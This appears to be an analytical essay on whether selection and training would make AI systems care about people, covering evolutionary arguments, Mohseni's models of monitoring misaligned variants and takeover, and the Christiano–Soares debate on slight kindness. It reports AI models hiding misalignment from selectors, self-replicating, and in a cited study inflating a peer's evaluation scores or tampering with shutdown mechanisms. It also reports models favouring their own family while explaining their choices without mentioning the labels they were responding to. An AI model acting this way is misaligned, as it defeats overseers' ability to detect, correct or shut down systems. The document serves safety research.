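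Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. For generations, breeders have chosen meek, obedient dogs and killed aggressive ones or stopped them from breeding. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this standard, AI systems are domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

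Boudry and Friederich add that AI development is less like natural evolution because it moves in large, planned steps and companies borrow ideas from each other. Competition also doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Air travel became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers, regulators and courts punished airlines that had accidents. AI has more uses than aircraft, and its inner workings are harder to understand. But breeders also worked for thousands of years without understanding genes, although some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

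This is a convincing reply to the claim that selection must make AI systems selfish, but a much weaker reason to expect them to care about people. As Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, a domesticated animal isn't necessarily safe. Some breeders wanted fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Even a breeder who wants kindness can select only for kind behaviour. In dogs, that may well have produced real affection, because a dog can't fake devotion for ten years, but an AI system might be able to.

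Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish system could hide its motives from the people selecting it. They reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce selfishness, AI systems would have to become gradually more selfish and deceptive over many generations without their developers ever reacting effectively. This is a fair point about where selfishness comes from, but A and B are already misaligned, perhaps because of a mistake in training, and selection based on behaviour would not remove them if they hid their misalignment well. Boudry and Friederich do not rule out disasters of that kind.

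Müller, Steels and Szathmáry continued the argument in *Evolvable AI* (2026), which distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry responded that they had overstated how close AI was to dangerous evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three answered that breeding can go wrong too, because testers see only how a system behaves and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

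Suppose a system does something terrible in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of catching it. If the system then has a million conversations with customers, the failure will occur about 100 times.

Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close AI is to it. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry describes natural selection as a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in nature. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution, which would also require the copies to differ in heritable ways that affect their spread. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh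 (2026) want regulators to have a measurable test for when an AI deployment becomes able to evolve.

Boudry and Friederich think very capable AI systems that escaped human control would probably plan their own development rather than evolve blindly. But the AI systems would then be the ones selecting traits, and they would have no reason to select for concern for people unless they already cared about people.

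### How strict the breeder must be

Mohseni has a model of what it takes to keep aligned variants from losing out. In this model, each variant spreads in proportion to the resources it keeps. An aligned variant leaves people a share x of its resources, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. The misaligned variant keeps 1 − σq on average and the aligned one keeps 1 − x, so the misaligned variant spreads when

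σq < x.

The penalty σ might be that a developer retires the variant, for example, or that customers stop using it. The table shows the result when aligned variants leave people 0.2 and the penalty is 0.3.

| Chance of detection | Misaligned variant keeps | Aligned variant keeps | Misaligned variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Spreads |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Spreads |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.80 | Dies out |

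The probability of detection has to be above 2/3 to protect the aligned variants. At 0.5, misaligned variants would spread, but slowly at first. If the variants reproduced in separate generations, a misaligned variant that began as 1% of the population would need about 76 generations to reach half. AI developers might take decades to produce that many generations, but software that copied and modified itself could produce them much faster.

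The result is worse if the monitors come from the population they monitor, since misaligned monitors don't report misaligned systems. If a fraction z of the population is misaligned, a detection rate of 0.8 falls to 0.8(1 − z). When z is one sixth, the detection rate is 2/3 and the expected penalty is exactly 0.2. Misaligned variants die out if z is below one sixth and take over if it is above, with each new one making detection less likely. Mohseni therefore recommends finding monitors outside the population.

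Harsher penalties help a great deal. Breeders who kill every aggressive dog they identify impose a penalty of 1. With that penalty, a detection rate only slightly above 0.2 is enough, and a rate of 0.8 would protect until three quarters of the population was misaligned. With a penalty below 0.2, even perfect detection fails. In these terms, Hendrycks and his critics disagree about how often people would catch misaligned systems and how severely they would punish them.

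More generous variants are also harder to protect. If aligned variants left people 0.25 instead of 0.2, a detection rate of 0.8 would no longer be enough, because the expected penalty would still be 0.24. A variant that left people slightly less than the others, but still enough that monitors wouldn't call it misaligned, would also have an advantage, so concern could shrink gradually without any variant being caught.

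All this assumes that a variant spreads faster if it keeps more resources. While people decide which systems to copy, the opposite may be true, because a system that gives its customers more can win more of them. That advantage depends on people keeping control over copying. A system that buys its own chips and makes its own copies gains nothing from satisfying customers, and giving chips away leaves it with fewer to run copies on.

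Selection can also reduce concern for people when every AI system cares about them somewhat. Each system benefits when people do well, regardless of who helps them, so each would rather another system did the helping. Suppose A and B each control half of all output, and A cares more. A gives people 20% of total output and keeps 30%, while B sees that people are already doing well and keeps its full 50%. B then grows faster than A until A can no longer give as much.

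Mohseni proves that if even one system with resources cares too little about people, their share eventually falls to or below the level that leaves them no better off than before AI. If all the systems care equally, they can share the burden, and people's share need not fall. In the coalition model, C protected people by refusing to join a group against them, but in Mohseni's model its generosity would slowly weaken it.

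Mohseni also added selection to the illustrative path described earlier, on which AI systems become more capable and more independent at the same time. In the starting population, 80% of systems had an alignment of at least 0.99 and 1% had none. Highly aligned systems monitored the others, but detection became harder as the systems grew more capable. The table shows how independent the systems were when people's average payoff fell below its pre-AI level.

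| Speed of selection | Independence when people fall below the baseline |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Slow | 0.71 |
| Medium | 0.54 |
| Fast | 0.36 |

On the same path, a single AI system with no concern for people leaves them below the baseline once independence reaches about 0.34. With fast selection, a population that started almost perfectly aligned therefore protected people only slightly longer than a system that had never cared about them. These figures depend on the assumed settings, and people stayed above the baseline for longer when detection didn't get worse as capability grew.

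## Might misaligned AI systems care about people a little anyway, and would that be enough?

Competition is unlikely to make AI systems start caring about people, but training might. Developers train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing, and the systems may pick up some human kindness from it. Suppose A still wanted as much hardware as it could get, but also slightly preferred that the people in the town did well. That might be enough for A to leave them alone if doing so meant giving up almost no hardware.

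### The case for a little kindness

Nate Soares and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued about this in the comments on Soares's 2023 post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano agreed that such values don't come free, but objected to the further idea that AI systems would care so little about people that they would use them as raw material.

Christiano defines kindness as respecting the preferences of existing weak agents, enough to make a trivial effort for them but not a big sacrifice. He measures it by the share of its resources an agent would devote to this. He thinks people would collectively devote far more than a millionth of theirs. He grants that people kill cows, but says they do it to get something they want, not for arbitrarily small reasons. Christiano understood Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI system's kindness would be below a trillionth.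 Since people are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, he found it strange to be so confident that the next ones would be a million times less kind.

He also gave reasons to expect some kindness from AI systems specifically. They learn by imitating people, who are somewhat kind, and training usually rewards kindness to people. A mind with many different preferences is more likely to have a kind one, and selection hardly acts against a preference that takes a trillionth of a system's resources to satisfy.

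An obvious objection is that any species would think its own quirks were normal, and it would be silly to predict that AI systems will love music because people do. Christiano replied that he chose to consider kindness because any species about to build a powerful AI system would want to know whether the system would be kind, not because people happen to be kind.

Sparing people would take a very small share of the resources of a system that had spread into space. By Yudkowsky's figure for the sunlight that reaches Earth, a millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,000 times what Earth receives. A system that reserved only a trillionth of its energy for people would need to control about 500 stars like the Sun to leave Earth its full sunlight.

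Sparing people would take a much larger share of the system's resources while it was still on Earth. A millionth of the planet's land is about 149 square kilometres, slightly less than Liechtenstein. To spare people, a slightly kind system would have to expand more slowly until it could get resources elsewhere. Rivals make this delay riskier, because a system that waits may fall behind one that doesn't, and the rival may then take the land anyway. Christiano himself put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because of rapid industrialisation and conflict.

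### Where human kindness came from

Soares thinks human kindness came from a particular history that AI systems won't share. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), he therefore doubts the hope that caring is an advantage wherever minds deal with one another. That hope rests on the idea that people can often detect partners who don't really care about them, and that those partners do worse, which is close to Frank's argument about conscience. An AI system with a similar kind of caring would then cooperate with people even if it didn't share their tastes in art or humour. *But why would the AI kill us?* explains why Soares expects even an indifferent system to destroy all life on Earth.

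According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky has listed about ten features of human history that may have produced kindness. For instance, people needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship, and used empathy to predict one another. Yudkowsky concludes that another kind of mind is unlikely to have followed the same path.

Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list. If many different things can each make a mind kinder, another mind will probably have some of them. Suppose there are ten causes, each enough to produce slight kindness, and an AI system has an independent 20% chance of having each one. The chance that it has at least one is 89%. If kindness needs all ten together, the chance is about one in ten million. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether each cause can produce kindness on its own or only in combination with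 others, which can't be determined from a list of causes.

Christiano found one argument on the other side compelling. Evolution shaped people's motives mostly before people were good at calculating, while developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. If kindness were a serious disadvantage in that training, it would eventually disappear. He doubts that it usually is. But competition could make kindness a serious disadvantage if companies trained their systems on negotiations or cyberattacks in which the kinder system loses.

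### Kind in what way?

Soares also doubts that an AI system that cared slightly about people would care about what they want. He accepts that a system spending a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in exactly the right way would have a decent chance of giving them an enjoyable future. But there are many ways to satisfy preferences. A system might grant wishes literally, in which case only the most careful people would survive. It also isn't obvious whether a system satisfying a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

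He isn't sure that people have the kindness Christiano describes, either. If he could satisfy the preferences of all fish for five dollars, he might do it, but he would rather spend the money helping them develop into creatures that understood friendship. The fish might not want that. An AI system could similarly use the few resources it set aside for people on something it considered better for them than what they wanted.

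Christiano replied that ordinary helpers don't behave like this. If the creatures they are trying to help hate the plan, the helpers try something else. They can learn that the creatures don't want to die by asking them, without a complete theory of what the creatures would want after long reflection. Another participant pointed out that a helper worried about doing harm can always leave the creatures alone.

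This seems right about survival, because few human preferences are easier to discover than the wish to stay alive. It is less convincing about everything else people want, such as having children or running their own affairs, where a well-meaning system with strong views could do a lot of damage.

A little humanity might not be reassuring either. One commenter on a later post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, pointed out that Buddha and Stalin were both human, and asked how many of your own children would have to face starvation before you would kill a dog for meat. Most people care about dogs but care far more about their children, and A might likewise care about people but care far more about hardware. Another participant in the 2023 discussion asked why a system that inherited a trace of kindness wouldn't also inherit a trace of pleasure in its enemies'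 suffering. Christiano agreed that a system might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want. He was arguing only against the view that it wouldn't care at all what happened to them.

### Would a more intelligent system be kinder?

Some people expect intelligence itself to produce moral concern, however a system was trained. On one version of this view, moral truths apply to every rational being, and a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them, be moved by them, and learn from them that people matter. Kant thought that the moral law binds any rational agent. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued more modestly that reasoning pushes people to extend their concern beyond their own group, because they can see that their own interests aren't special from an impartial point of view.

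The usual reply is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence, meaning skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, can go with almost any final goal. B could write an excellent essay on why the town's residents matter and still care only about the figure in its accounts, just as a con artist can understand why fraud is wrong and still commit it. Even if moral truths exist, the thesis implies that an agent could know them without changing what it wants.

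One response is that a truly intelligent mind could also question its goals. But it would need some standard for judging them, and B's might be whether having a goal makes the figure larger. Defenders of convergence need to show that reason supplies a different standard and gives every reasoner a motive to follow it. Philosophers have disagreed about this since at least Hume, who thought reason alone could never move anyone to act.

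The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, so it doesn't establish which minds training is likely to produce. Soares and Christiano could both accept it. It implies that we can't rely on intelligence alone to make AI systems kind, but it doesn't show that slight kindness is rare.

Moral reflection might not help people. One participant in the 2023 discussion expected that, after enough reflection, he would stop giving special consideration to beings that happened to be alive in 2022. He might prefer to give the resources to possible minds that seemed better to him. An AI system could reason the same way and replace people with happier creatures. Another participant replied that a system with any kindness would foresee this result and steer its reflection away from it. The first participant answered that the process might never feel horrifying to the system, even if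 it horrified everyone else.

### How models treat other models

Experiments on today's models can show whether training has produced anything like care, though they can't settle what a superintelligence would want. Cassel and colleagues looked for it in the five models they tested on the shared computing queue: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They studied concern for other AI models, not for people. What they call "welfare regard" is close to concern as defined here.

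The queue was one of seven settings. In another, the model managed a subagent (a second model working under its direction), and a reviewer posted hostile comments about the subagent's code. The researchers recorded whether the model comforted the subagent. In a third, the model was working on its own task when a peer posted on a message board that it was struggling with a proof. In other tasks, the model designed experiments that might harm another model, if models can be harmed.

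Averaged across the settings, Claude appeared to show regard for others' welfare 38% of the time, compared with 27–32% for the other models. (The researchers are from Anthropic, which makes Claude, or its fellowship programme.) Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a subagent in 43% of cases but supported a struggling peer in only 14%. Kimi treated the two about equally, and Grok almost never comforted either. A model managing a subagent may feel responsible for it, or may have learned from human writing that good managers are supportive.

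Claude's assigned role also made a large difference in a task about sharing computing capacity. Claude nearly always gave some up when the instructions made it responsible for allocating capacity among all the agents, but almost never did when they made it responsible only for its own service.

Some results look like genuine concern. Claude was much more likely to abandon its own task for a peer that expressed severe distress than for one that seemed fine. In another test, it could interrupt a conversation in which one agent was abusing another, but doing so would leave other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when it would miss fewer than three reviews, and did so less often as the number rose. A system that cared slightly would behave like this, helping when it had to give up little but stopping as the sacrifice grew.

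Other results are less reassuring. Claude showed regard for models from its own family 48% of the time and for other models 36% of the time. Gemini also favoured its own family, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. To find out what Claude was responding to, the researchers switched the labels on its partners in a resource-sharing task. Claude shared 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. Claude usually didn't mention the label when explaining its choices. It described sharing with a supposed Claude model as efficient, and refusing to share with a supposed outsider as focusing on its task.

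Claude also expressed more concern about larger models than smaller ones when it designed experiments on them. When asked to make a false promise to a tiny model, it decided that lying to something so small wasn't a meaningful ethical issue. That may be a sensible judgement about which models could have feelings, but a superintelligence that applied the same reasoning when it compared people with itself might conclude that they are too small to deserve much concern.

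Cassel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that concern for the recipient caused any of this behaviour. A model might instead be averse to signs of distress in general, or might be following human manners. Cassel and colleagues also don't claim that models have welfare, or that regard for other models leads to collusion. The models may have suspected they were being tested, though they said so in fewer than 1% of transcripts.

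Even if the concern is real, it could work against people. Monitoring, retraining and shutdown are ways to control a dangerous AI system, and a model that sees these measures as harms has a reason to protect the system from them. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Potter and others in which all eight frontier models tested acted to save another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its evaluation scores or tampering with the shutdown mechanism. A system that cared equally about people and AI systems would have to weigh their interests against each other, and there might soon be many more AI systems than people.

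### People compared with AI systems

Cassel and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Xie and others that used trust games to compare how language-model agents treat people and AI systems. In a trust game, one player sends money, which is multiplied before it reaches a second player, who decides how much to return. Most of the agents sent less to AI partners than to people. This is mildly encouraging, but it's hard to separate care from trust in such a game, because an agent might send less to an AI system if it expects less back. The models are also about two years old.

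Laurito and others found in 2025 that language models choosing between two products, academic papers or films tended to pick the one described by a language model over the one described by a person. The models may have been responding to the style of the descriptions regardless of who wrote them, so this isn't evidence of loyalty to AI systems. But someone who writes her own job application could still lose out to an applicant who used a chatbot, even if the model reading the applications isn't biased against people themselves.

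Neither experiment required a model to choose between a person's welfare and another model's. Researchers could adapt Cassel and colleagues' shared queue to compare how a model treats each, by telling it that the waiting jobs belonged to a person in one version and to an AI system in another. If the model shared less with the person, or shared with her only when she could complain to its developer, its apparent care for other models would be little reason to expect it to care about people.

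### A small weight may buy nothing

If A does care slightly about people, whether it gives them a small share of its resources depends on how it combines its preferences. Christiano's measure works best for a system whose preferences each control a budget, like departments in a company. In Mohseni's model, a system instead values outcomes by a weighted sum, with weight α on people's payoff and 1 − α on its own output. Such a system may give people nothing if every unit of resources adds more to that sum when spent elsewhere.

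Let the system be fully independent, and suppose people can't resist it, so that anything it gives them comes from care. It raises their share x until

α × s × e^(−sx) = (1 − α) × κ.

The left side is what the AI gains from giving people a little more, because it cares about them, and the right side is the output it loses by doing so. If the left side is smaller even when x is 0, the AI gives people nothing. The table shows the share the AI chooses to give them when s, the productivity of resources in human hands, is 5. At that value of s, people need a share of 0.2 to be as well off as they were before AI.

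| Weight on people (α) | Share given at capability 1 | Share given at capability 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.32 |

People get nothing even at a weight of 0.1, which is much more than a slight preference. The cut-off depends heavily on how few resources people need. At a capability of 1, a weight of one in a million is enough to leave people as well off as before AI if s is about 2.7 million, which means they need only one part in 2.7 million of the resources. So Christiano could be right about a system once it has the resources of many stars, even if Mohseni is right about it while it still has only one planet.

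Care for the wrong thing makes matters worse, as Soares suspected. Mohseni considers a system that cares about a proxy, an imperfect measure of how people are doing. If ψ is the fraction of the proxy that follows people's real payoff, the system behaves as though its weight were

αψ / (1 − α + αψ).

With α at 0.5 and ψ at 0.2, the effective weight is 0.17, and the share in the table falls from 0.32 to 0. This is a fairly mild case, because Mohseni treats the rest of the proxy as a constant that the system can't affect. If the proxy were the number of people who report being happy, the system might spend resources changing the reports.

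### If a tenth of AI systems cared

The discussion so far has considered only one AI system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, but if many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn this into a simple bargaining model. If the systems bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones get a share of resources proportional to their numbers, and people get that share through them. If a tenth of the systems were aligned, people would get about a tenth of the resources for certain, instead of a 10% chance of everything. Most people would prefer the certain tenth, since it would keep them alive and the other 90% of the resources would add much less.

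But Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt their model. The systems might fight. Misaligned systems might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned ones around. And aligned systems might be weaker, because making a system safe may make it less capable. If 20 systems included two aligned ones that were each half as strong as the others, their share of the total strength would be about 5% instead of 10%.

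Both arguments rely on averaging over a large population, which works only if the systems turn out differently from one another. Suppose there are 20 systems, each with a 10% chance of caring about people.

| | Independent chances | One shared history decides for all |
|---|---|---|
| At least one system cares | 88% | 10% |
| At least half of them care | About 1 in 140,000 | 10% |
| Average number that care | 2 | 2 |

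If one caring system is enough to protect people, they are better off when developers use very different training methods. If half of the systems need to care, a shared history is far better, because it's the only realistic way to get that many. Real developers are somewhere between the two columns, given how much data and technique they share. If the columns were equally likely to be right, the chance of at least one caring system would be 49%.

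### Who pays for people?

Mohseni says Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a single well-aligned system could be enough. In their reply, they claim only that aligned systems might be able to constrain misaligned ones. In the earlier coalition example, one partly aligned system could protect people when the balance of strength was right. Mohseni's objection is about what happens later, when someone has to keep supporting people.

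Each system that cares about people would rather another system provide for them, so people's welfare is a public good among these systems, like the common pot in the experiments with language models. In equilibrium, a system contributes only if every system that cares more about people has already given everything it has.

Suppose A has a weight of 0.5 on people, B has a weight of 0.4, and each controls half of all output at a capability of 1. The table gives A's preferred share for people as 32% of output and B's as 24%.

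1. A gives people 32% and keeps 18%. B sees that people already have more than it would have given them, so it keeps its full 50%.
2. B grows faster than A. Once A's share of output drops below 32%, A gives away everything it has, and people's share shrinks with A's.
3. When people's share reaches 24%, B begins to contribute and stops it from falling further.

People end up with the share that B, the less caring system, wanted them to have, which is still above the 20% they need. If B's weight were 0.3, they would end up with 15%. If it were 0.1, their share would shrink towards zero, even though A cared about them as much as before.

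The same arithmetic applies to the aligned tenth. Suppose two of 20 equal systems care about people, so together they control 10% of output. If s is 5, people need 20% of output, and the two systems can't support them even by giving everything away. If s is 100, people need only 1%, a tenth of what the two control. The two could provide that, but they would still grow more slowly than the other 18.

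Mohseni's systems, though, decide what to give in each period without considering how it will affect their future strength. A patient system that cared about people would give them enough to live on, invest the rest, and give more later. It might have to let people go without things it could easily provide, because giving more now would leave it less able to protect them.

The systems in this model can't make deals with each other either. If they could, A could refuse to contribute unless B did too, and the threat would have some force because B would rather contribute than see people get nothing. It wouldn't work on a system that gave people a weight of only 0.1, because that system wouldn't contribute even if nobody else did. A would have to offer it something else it wanted or be strong enough to make it contribute.
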